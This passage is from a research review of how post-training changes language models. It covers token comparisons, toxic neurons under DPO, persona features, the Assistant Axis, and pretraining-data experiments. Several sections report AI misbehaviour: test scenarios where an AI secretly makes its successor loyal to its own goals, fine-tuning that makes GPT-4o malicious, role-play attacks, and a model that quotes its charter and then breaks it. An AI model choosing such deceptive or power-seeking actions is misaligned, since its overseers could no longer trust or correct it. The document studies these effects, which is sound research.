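$\Delta W$ was trained to reproduce the tuned model's probabilities. This adjustment can make some tokens more likely and others less likely, but it can't change how the model combines information from earlier in the text.

| Llama 2 model and test | Base | Adjusted output layer | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, school mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
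| 7B, truthful and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, truthful and informative | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The adjusted layer matched full tuning on tests of harmful and toxic output. Chen and colleagues report that it recovered an average of 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. It also removed nearly all the divergence between the two models in the first ten or so tokens, but much less of it in later tokens.

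One of their examples shows what was missing. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the adjusted layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated the three subtotals as $204, $160 and $330, but then gave their sum as $894. The fully tuned model gave the correct total, $694. For the first digit of the total, the base model's top choice was 8 and the tuned model's was 6.

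Chen and colleagues classify whatever the output layer can learn as superficial. In this example, though, the change of style did much to improve the mathematics, because an answer that opens with "To find the total cost" leads to a calculation in steps. A base model that can multiply but immediately writes a sum gives wrong answers, and teaching it to show its working makes more of them right. Style and ability are therefore hard to separate when a model reasons in the text it writes.

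### The shortest program that does the job

Part of the dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable. They asked how much information someone has to add to a base model to reach a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as

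$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

$P_\theta$ is a computer program that can use the model, and its length is counted in bits. The program must contain everything else it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. In this form, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available, when they would otherwise need a very long one.

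No procedure can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers searched for short programs and used the length of the shortest one they found as an upper limit. They used the model to compress the prompts and training examples. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten, so text that the model predicts well takes very little space.

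Without help, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Following precisely worded instructions required many more bits, and the models reached their best scores with somewhat more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

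The measure puts the earlier evidence on one scale. Prompts such as URIAL gave the shortest programs and modest gains, small sets of training examples did best at middle lengths, and changes to the parameters gave the highest scores at the greatest length. This pattern is also consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves. A program of 151 kilobytes took OLMo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and far longer programs did not improve much on that. Because a short program can produce the first large gain but further gains require much longer ones, whether tuning looks superficial depends on the target score. Adjusting Chen and colleagues' output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict "superficial" to that layer.

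They also measured what post-training adds. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely helped the post-trained version, because it did nearly as well as it could from the start. Post-training also raised the best score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both models' post-training had included training data for GSM8K, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

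This gives the hypothesis a clear meaning but doesn't quite settle it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for tuning to count as superficial. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program, which can take a large dataset and many training runs. A short program can also have a large effect. The instruction "answer in French" takes only a few bits, yet it changes almost every word of the answer.

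### How much a few tokens can change

The same problem affects any count of changed tokens. In the donut example, the wrong digit is only one of more than a hundred tokens, but it makes the answer wrong. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured the effect of such tokens directly. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. SimpleRL, which was trained more cautiously, had almost the same next-token distribution as the base model at over 98% of positions. DAPO, which was trained without a KL penalty, did so at over 83%.

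The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and replaced its token with one from the reinforcement-learned model wherever the two models' distributions differed strongly. They also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions.

| Model writing the solution | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
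|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% (38) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% (29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

In each case, changing at most a tenth of the tokens was enough to produce or remove the whole gain from training. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, and even the first few had a noticeable effect, because the rest of the solution continued from them. Many of the base model's substitutes looked as reasonable to a human reader as the tokens they replaced.

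This changes how to read Lin and colleagues' percentages. At the positions where the distributions differed strongly, over 80% of DAPO's first choices were among the base model's top three, as were over 90% of SimpleRL's. Lin and colleagues would classify those positions as unshifted or marginal, so their 92.2% includes the kind of change that improved the mathematics results. The swaps also show how much the base model could already do, since it wrote more than nine tenths of each improved solution. But it needed the trained model to determine where to make a different choice and what to choose.

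The experiment concerns reinforcement learning with checked answers, so its numbers don't apply to RLHF. They don't apply to instruction tuning either, because when the team trained the same base model on worked solutions, the changes spread over far more positions, as expected when the loss covers every token.

All these comparisons also depend on what the base model was trained on. Lin and colleagues used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Newer base models may have been trained on instruction data in mid-training, and web pages increasingly contain text written by chatbots. The share of unchanged tokens would then overstate how much of the tuned model's behaviour comes from ordinary human writing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on checkpoints from the end of the first training stage, which should reduce this problem. Binz and colleagues found a growing gap between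 base and tuned Qwen models in predicting human behaviour, which suggests that the two kinds of model have not been converging, at least on that task.

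## What changes inside the network

Tuning mostly leaves the parts of a base model that produce bad continuations in place and changes how often the model uses them. The evidence comes from comparing networks' internal workings before and after training. Early experiments on small models suggested that tuning bypasses a few intact parts. Later work confirms that these parts survive, but finds that tuning bypasses them through many small changes spread across the network.

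### Tools for looking inside

At each token position, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers $h$, the model's internal state at that point. Researchers look for directions in the space of these states. A direction is a fixed list of numbers $v$ of the same length as $h$, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the state lies along it.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is toxic, from the state alone. If the probe succeeds, the state contains the information, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each state from a few directions drawn from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by reading the texts in which it is most active.

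Neither tool shows what causes the model's behaviour. For that, researchers use steering, which adds a direction to the state while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. In activation patching, researchers instead copy internal activity from one model into another and check which behaviour transfers with it.

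### Toxic words in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO affects toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe correctly classified 94% of held-out comments and gave them a direction for toxicity.

They then looked for the weights that push the state in this direction. Each of the model's 24 layers has a block of 4,096 neurons, which adds the following to the state:

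$$\sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the state entering the block. The key $k_i$ determines which states activate neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is what the neuron then contributes. The function $g$ leaves positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 neurons whose values aligned most closely with the toxicity direction. Comparing a value with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. One neuron promoted mostly swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

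Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic, until it stopped improving, after about 6,000 pairs. They measured toxicity on 1,199 prompts that tend to make language models produce very toxic text.

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 |
| Original, with one toxic value subtracted from the final state | 0.305 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |
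| After DPO, with the keys of seven toxic neurons multiplied by ten | 0.458 |

DPO had barely changed the weights. Every block of parameters, including the toxic neurons, still pointed in almost the same direction as before (cosine similarity above 0.99). But small adjustments in the earlier layers together moved the model's internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons became less active. The tuned model completed "You are such a piece of" with "work". Multiplying seven of these neurons' keys by ten made the neurons respond strongly again, and toxicity returned to its original level.

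The last row of the table shows that the tuned model still contained what it needed to write toxic text. It doesn't show that DPO worked by quieting those seven neurons, because a tenfold increase could overwhelm many other kinds of change. The training data also made a tidy result more likely. The researchers had steered GPT-2 with their own probe to write the toxic half of each pair, so DPO taught the model to avoid the same direction they later examined.

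Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by setting the 256 most toxic neurons in untuned models to their average activity after DPO and changing nothing else. If those neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does under DPO. This patch achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

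The rest came from slight shifts in neurons throughout the network. Just over half of them moved the state away from toxicity and the others moved it closer, so the improvement was the difference between two large, opposing sums. Of the neurons that moved it away, some promoted toxic text and had become less active, while others suppressed it and had become more active. Patching all the neurons that moved the state away from toxicity reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. Lee and colleagues were right that the toxic neurons survive, but avoiding them accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect.

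### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied the same question in networks whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some with a tool that turns a short program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

In one test, Jain and colleagues took a network that could count the a's in a string and fine-tuned it to count the b's instead. They arranged the examples so that the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string had three more b's than a's, for example, the network could count the a's as before and add three. Networks tended to learn this kind of small correction, which the researchers call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour, and a probe could still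 read the old answer from the network's internal state. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, a little more training on the original data quickly revived it. Models trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly.

A wrapper was certain to be enough in the counting task because the task had a shortcut, and few real tuning tasks have one so simple. Wrappers also tended to be in the later layers, whereas the changes in GPT-2 were spread out. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, explains the difference because it discourages large changes in any one place.

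### Information that does not reach the answer

If tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned, a base model should sometimes contain the right answer and still give the wrong one. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found this using true and false statements, some negated, such as "Lyon is not in Spain". In all six open model families tested, probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models gave answers that didn't reflect this information, and post-training corrected those answers.

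On average, post-training made the same models less accurate at another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and were often reversed. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the tuning data. This improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. A small amount of training can therefore connect a model's answers to information it already has, but the connection may be wrong for a different kind of text.

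Laubrock also found that, in two models with published checkpoints from each stage of tuning, the change in authorship judgements came during instruction tuning. By joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, Laubrock traced the change to weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, copying the states at the positions after the text transferred the change, but copying the states of the text itself did not. So tuning can alter the network's early layers while leaving the later representation of a text largely unchanged. This conflicts with the idea that tuning adds a wrapper near the end of the network, and it helps explain why retraining only the output layer recovered just part of the gain from tuning in Llama 2.

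### Features for kinds of character

Toxic vocabulary is a narrow fault, whereas a careless or malicious character affects many aspects of a writer's text at once. The persona selection model holds that tuning works on such characters. If so, a network should contain directions that represent them.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the method, they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between its internal states:

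$$v_{\text{trait}} = \text{average state with the trait} - \text{average state without it}.$$

Persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's character, and steering the model with them could strengthen or weaken the change. Such vectors form long before tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they change most in early pretraining and are refined throughout the rest of it.

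In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in GPT-4o without choosing the traits in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's states as it processed pretraining text. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, which made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and checked which features had become more active. They steered the original model with 1,000 of these and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers.

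The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In web text it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Most of the other nine involved sarcasm or fiction, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

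The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. A model can therefore give a wrong answer because it is imitating a writer who isn't trying to be right, even if it could produce the correct one.

Features can also reveal changes that sampling misses. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still gave no malicious answers in the behavioural test.

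Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a well-behaved model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers malicious. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but only training a model without such stories could show that the stories created them.

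### The Assistant Axis

The helpful character that tuning aims for also corresponds to a direction in the model's internal states. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and again as the default assistant. They averaged the internal states for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average state of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

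Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the same answers, its states varied in nearly the same directions. Lu and colleagues also added the axis to two base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. However, as in the word-by-word comparisons, tuning had already shaped what the base models were given, since both the answers and the axis came from tuned models. The experiment shows that the axis has a related meaning in base models, but not that they would use it as much on their own.

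Tuned models can drift away from the assistant end during a conversation. The researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tuned models stayed close to the default while helping with code or writing, but drifted when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, so practical questions could bring a drifting model back. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply.

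Drift made harmful answers more likely, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and the role mattered too. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues then set a minimum $\tau$ for the state's position along the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

The method leaves a state above the minimum $\tau$ unchanged and raises one below it to $\tau$. Applying it in several layers reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The paper concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. But its results concern harm and role-play, and don't show that a model gives less accurate answers as it drifts from the assistant.

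### How the training method matters

Most of these studies compare a model before and after one kind of tuning. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse harmful requests. One was ordinary instruction tuning. Another added written reasoning before each decision. The last was ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They used three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

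| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Instruction tuning with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% |

In all three models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from instruction tuning and ORPO, which were more alike. The effect of steering toward refusal also depended on the base model. In Llama, strong steering cut accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from 28–36% to 4% or less, so refusal and general ability must overlap there. In Gemma, the same kind of steering barely affected accuracy.

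The comparison isn't exact, because ORPO used fewer prompts and also included examples of bad answers. In one check, 7% of harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same model. The study covers only refusal, so the results may not apply to accuracy or clarity.

By contrast, *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different post-training methods change the weights in equivalent ways, rescaling them almost evenly and rotating them consistently. Both findings can be true, because two sets of changes can look alike overall but act on different features, and the experiments on GPT-2 showed that tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in behaviour.

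Some methods may weaken a representation as well as change how the model uses it, so "routing around" does not fully describe every method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found that DPO and ORPO can make it harder to tell good answers from bad ones using the model's internal state. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, preserved the difference better.

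The preference data also determines which features tuning strengthens, and these can include traits that merely tend to accompany the preferred answers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to find such traits in Dolci, an open preference dataset, before training on it. They found signals for sycophancy and heavy formatting. Training on the data made a model easier to jailbreak than it was after instruction tuning alone.

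### What the tools tend to miss

The evidence that tuning reuses old features partly reflects how researchers look for features. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important features to form during pretraining, so it was poorly suited to finding any that tuning had created. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, should avoid this problem. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that the standard version favours shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' states lowers the training loss more than one that helps rebuild only one model's.

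Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and label shared features as new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that most of the features one common type of crosscoder marked as exclusive to the tuned model were artefacts of the method, although some were real. Current tools can therefore show that many features survive tuning, but they can't reliably measure what share of a tuned model's features is new.

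Steering can show that a direction is able to cause a behaviour, but not that it usually does. Wang and colleagues increased the strength of each feature until up to 10% of answers became incoherent, and an ordinary prompt may never change the network's state that much. Their evidence is stronger than steering alone because the toxic persona feature also became more active without steering in every malicious model they examined.

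Results can also depend on training details unrelated to the behaviour under study. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained the same artificial quirk into models using two differently generated datasets. The quirk was consistently harder to detect inside the models trained on one dataset, and the ranking of training methods also differed between the datasets.

Most of the evidence comes from open models of modest size, since outsiders can't inspect the internal states of commercial ones. The DPO experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues studied models of up to 70 billion but left out those trained to reason. The main exception is GPT-4o, which OpenAI's researchers studied after brief fine-tuning on narrow data. A full post-training run is much longer and more varied, and Wang and colleagues warn that it might change a model's representations too much for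 the same autoencoder to work.

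## Training experiments: different pretraining data, and further training

Models that differ only in their pretraining text can behave very differently after the same tuning. This effect can be fragile. In one experiment, 164 tuning examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier text.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that old patterns remain in a tuned model, that they influence its ordinary answers, and that they return easily with further training. The claims differ because a pattern can remain without affecting ordinary answers, or affect them without ever returning in full. Experiments that vary the pretraining data test whether old patterns influence answers, and experiments that train the tuned model further test whether they return easily. Either kind of experiment can show that a pattern remains, for instance if a model relearns a behaviour faster than it first learned it.

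### The same tuning for four base models

The web has a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes an AI assistant behave worse. The researchers compared four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI using a list of key terms, which flagged about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI took the bad action in one model's synthetic documents and the good action in the other's.

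All four models then went through the same tuning, which was supervised training on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. Each of the 2,671 test questions described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The prompt described the model only as an AI assistant in the middle column, and as helpful, honest and harmless in the last column.

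| Text about AI in pretraining | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Good behaviour added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Before tuning, the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with added text showing good behaviour was 35.5 percentage points. After tuning, it was 28.6 points, about four fifths as large. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the questions, which could have made the test too easy, but the gap after tuning was about as large (38.8% against 9.6%) on another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, that had no matching documents.

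The model trained on added examples of bad behaviour was the worst of the four before tuning but, surprisingly, ended up better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for tuning to target.

The gap probably persisted partly because the safety examples in the tuning data dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. On personality questionnaires, tuning removed most of the differences between the models. OLMo 3 7B, the open model whose tuning recipe Tice and colleagues followed, chose the bad action only 13.6% of the time without training on any of the synthetic documents, so a model can reach a low rate without them.

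Each result also comes from a single training run, and picking one of two described actions is much simpler than writing an answer. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text influences choices that tuning doesn't directly target, but it didn't measure whether careless writing in the pretraining data makes a tuned model's explanations more careless.

### The order of the training text

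Tice and colleagues also trained models with the synthetic documents added only near the end of pretraining. These models were trained on about one eleventh as much synthetic text as the ones above.

| Synthetic text and when it came | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour, last tenth or so | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour, final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 47.5% |
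| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour, last tenth or so | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour, final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Text added late in training had a stronger effect on the base models, even though there was less of it. Bad text added late also left the tuned models worse than ordinary web text did. For good text, starting early gave the best tuned model, though adding it at the very end came close. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for these patterns.

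The text a model trains on just before instruction tuning can also make a difference that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, then gave all six the same instruction tuning. The tuned copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

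All the copies then went through identical DPO on 60,000 preference pairs, which made them refuse less. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the copy that had last trained on web text and by 24.0 points for the copy that had last trained on safety text, which paired harmful drafts with criticism and corrections. On one set of unsafe questions, the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection against this decline.

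The researchers also trained two copies of the model on the same web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. The protection appeared only when the safety text came last. It almost disappeared when the starting model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 8,000 times the 500 million tokens of safety text. A large commercial model would presumably need far more safety text for the same effect.

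In this experiment, pretraining left a trace that affected no measured answer until further training revealed it. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* that a more specific prompt can also reveal such a trace. They invented a small language of short profiles with strict rules, for example that anyone called Bob must be a builder. One group of small networks trained on text in which 40% of the sentences broke a rule. For the other group, the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, so the total number of rule-breaking sentences was about the same. They then fine-tuned both groups on correct sentences only.

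After fine-tuning, the networks almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely, so the two groups looked equally good in free samples. The researchers then used 250 prompts that each set up a rule and stopped just before the word it determined. On these prompts, the networks trained on a constant mix of good and bad text gave clearly more probability to rule-breaking words than the other group did.

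A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests why order matters. Small networks learned two tasks, copying the first letter of a string and copying the last, and were then trained to refuse one of them. Networks that had trained equally on both tasks from the start also began refusing the other task. This happened much less in networks that had started mostly with one task. In the first group, both tasks relied on the same component, and disabling it damaged both. In the second group, disabling that component cut accuracy on one task to 2% and left the other at 99%. Tuning can suppress one behaviour with less effect on another if the network uses different parts for each.

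The two studies seem to disagree about bad text placed late in pretraining. It helped the networks trained on the invented language but harmed the models that Tice and colleagues trained, and the studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Bruijns and colleagues kept the total amount of bad text the same and fine-tuned on exactly the rules they tested, while Tice and colleagues changed both the amount and the timing and tuned on other topics. The safest conclusion is that the order of pretraining text can matter after tuning, but we can't yet predict whether a given order will help or harm.

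### When a few tuning examples outweigh earlier text

The strongest evidence against a lasting influence comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They had models assign ships to trade routes under one of two invented policies, either following a charter of fair rules or maximising profit. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing one of the policies. They then gave it general instruction tuning and trained it on 8,192 examples of the task.

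In these examples both policies led to the same choice, so the examples alone couldn't determine which one the model should learn. Which one it learned depended on the earlier documents. On new cases where the policies disagreed, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. But the model trained on charter documents could still explain the charter, and said it preferred following rules to making money, about as often as before.

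The earlier text also had a limited effect on behaviour that the tuning examples left out. In another version, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. All models learned those five. On the other two, charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53%, but raised the smaller Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone applying them.

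Replacing supervised examples with reinforcement learning weakened the effect again. For a Gemma 4 model that didn't write out its reasoning, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised training but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable option anyway.

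These results don't contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose tuning data contained little that bore directly on the test. Pretraining text seems to matter most when the tuning examples leave several ways to behave open, and clear examples of the desired behaviour can quickly override its influence. A model's tendency to give good answers to ordinary questions probably comes mostly from the tuning examples, because tuning sets contain hundreds of thousands of such answers, though nobody has tested this directly.

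### Reinforcement learning from different starting points

The reweighting formula predicts that reinforcement learning multiplies the starting model's probabilities. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded the model only if its output contained a specific film quotation. For each base model, they made one version that already produced the quotation fairly often and another that never did.

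| Model and version | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, probability raised | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, probability suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probability raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probability suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Training succeeded almost completely when the starting probability was 3.5%, but barely at all when it was 0.5%. In the formula, even a tiny probability can grow, but in practice training can't reward an answer until the model has sampled it. If a model would write a particular good answer once in 100,000 attempts, a run with 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of producing it at least once.

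Partial credit can overcome this limit. In a second task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to solve one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the final answer earned a reward, and to 92.2% when another language model also gave credit for five intermediate steps. Its new solutions combined steps it had previously produced only separately. Training and testing used the same problem, so the result shows how the reward guides learning but is weak evidence of general mathematical skill.

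With partial credit for intermediate steps, the version trained against the correct answer still scored 0%, though it earned more and more of that credit. Reinforcement learning can therefore build behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, if each step toward it is likely enough to appear and earns a reward.

Clay and colleagues also gave rewards at random. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, this improved a Qwen model that was already good at mathematics. Its most common answers were usually right, and training reinforced whatever was common. The same treatment cut an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. Because the rewards carried no information, the outcome depended on the starting model and the choice of prompts.

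### Labelling or removing bad text

If bad text leaves lasting traces, developers could deal with it before tuning, for example by labeling it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence or line of the training documents and put a "good" marker in front of it if the score reached a threshold, or a "bad" marker if it didn't. The model still learned from all of the text, but it learned to associate each kind with its marker. To get good text, a user starts the prompt with the "good" marker. The software prevents the model from writing either marker.

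If the model is treated as a mixture of careful and careless writers, a "good" marker is strong evidence for a careful one. Suppose that each kind of writer produced half of the text and that the scorer labels 90% of each half correctly. After a "good" marker, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a careful writer. Careless lines in the prompt can still cancel this advantage. If the marker counts as just one piece of evidence and each careless line triples the odds of a careless writer, two such lines bring the odds back to even.

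The markers work best when they are present from the start of pretraining. When the researchers introduced them to an already pretrained model, its behaviour and abilities got noticeably worse over the first 100 million tokens.

The other option is to filter bad text out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text about dangerous biology. The resulting models still lacked most of this knowledge after as much as 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. Further training had little to bring back because the models had learned little about the subject in pretraining, whereas tuning only makes a model less likely to use what it has learned. The filtered models could still use such information if it appeared in the prompt.

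Filtering works less well for behaviour. In the experiment of Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices after tuning from 41.0% to 31.4%. Adding good examples lowered it to 12.4%, and doing both lowered it only slightly further, to 10.6%. Removing text about a situation takes away the good examples along with the bad ones. The same problem would arise for answer quality, because a developer who deleted a forum full of wrong answers would also delete the replies that correct them.

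### When bad text makes correction easier

Removing bad text from pretraining data can even make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) knew that alignment methods tend to bypass toxic mechanisms without erasing them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they asked whether a model that had learned more about toxic language could avoid it more precisely. They pretrained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%.

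Their explanation starts from the fact that a network has to represent far more features than its internal state has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. They measure the overlap of feature $i$, whose direction is the unit vector $v_i$, as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

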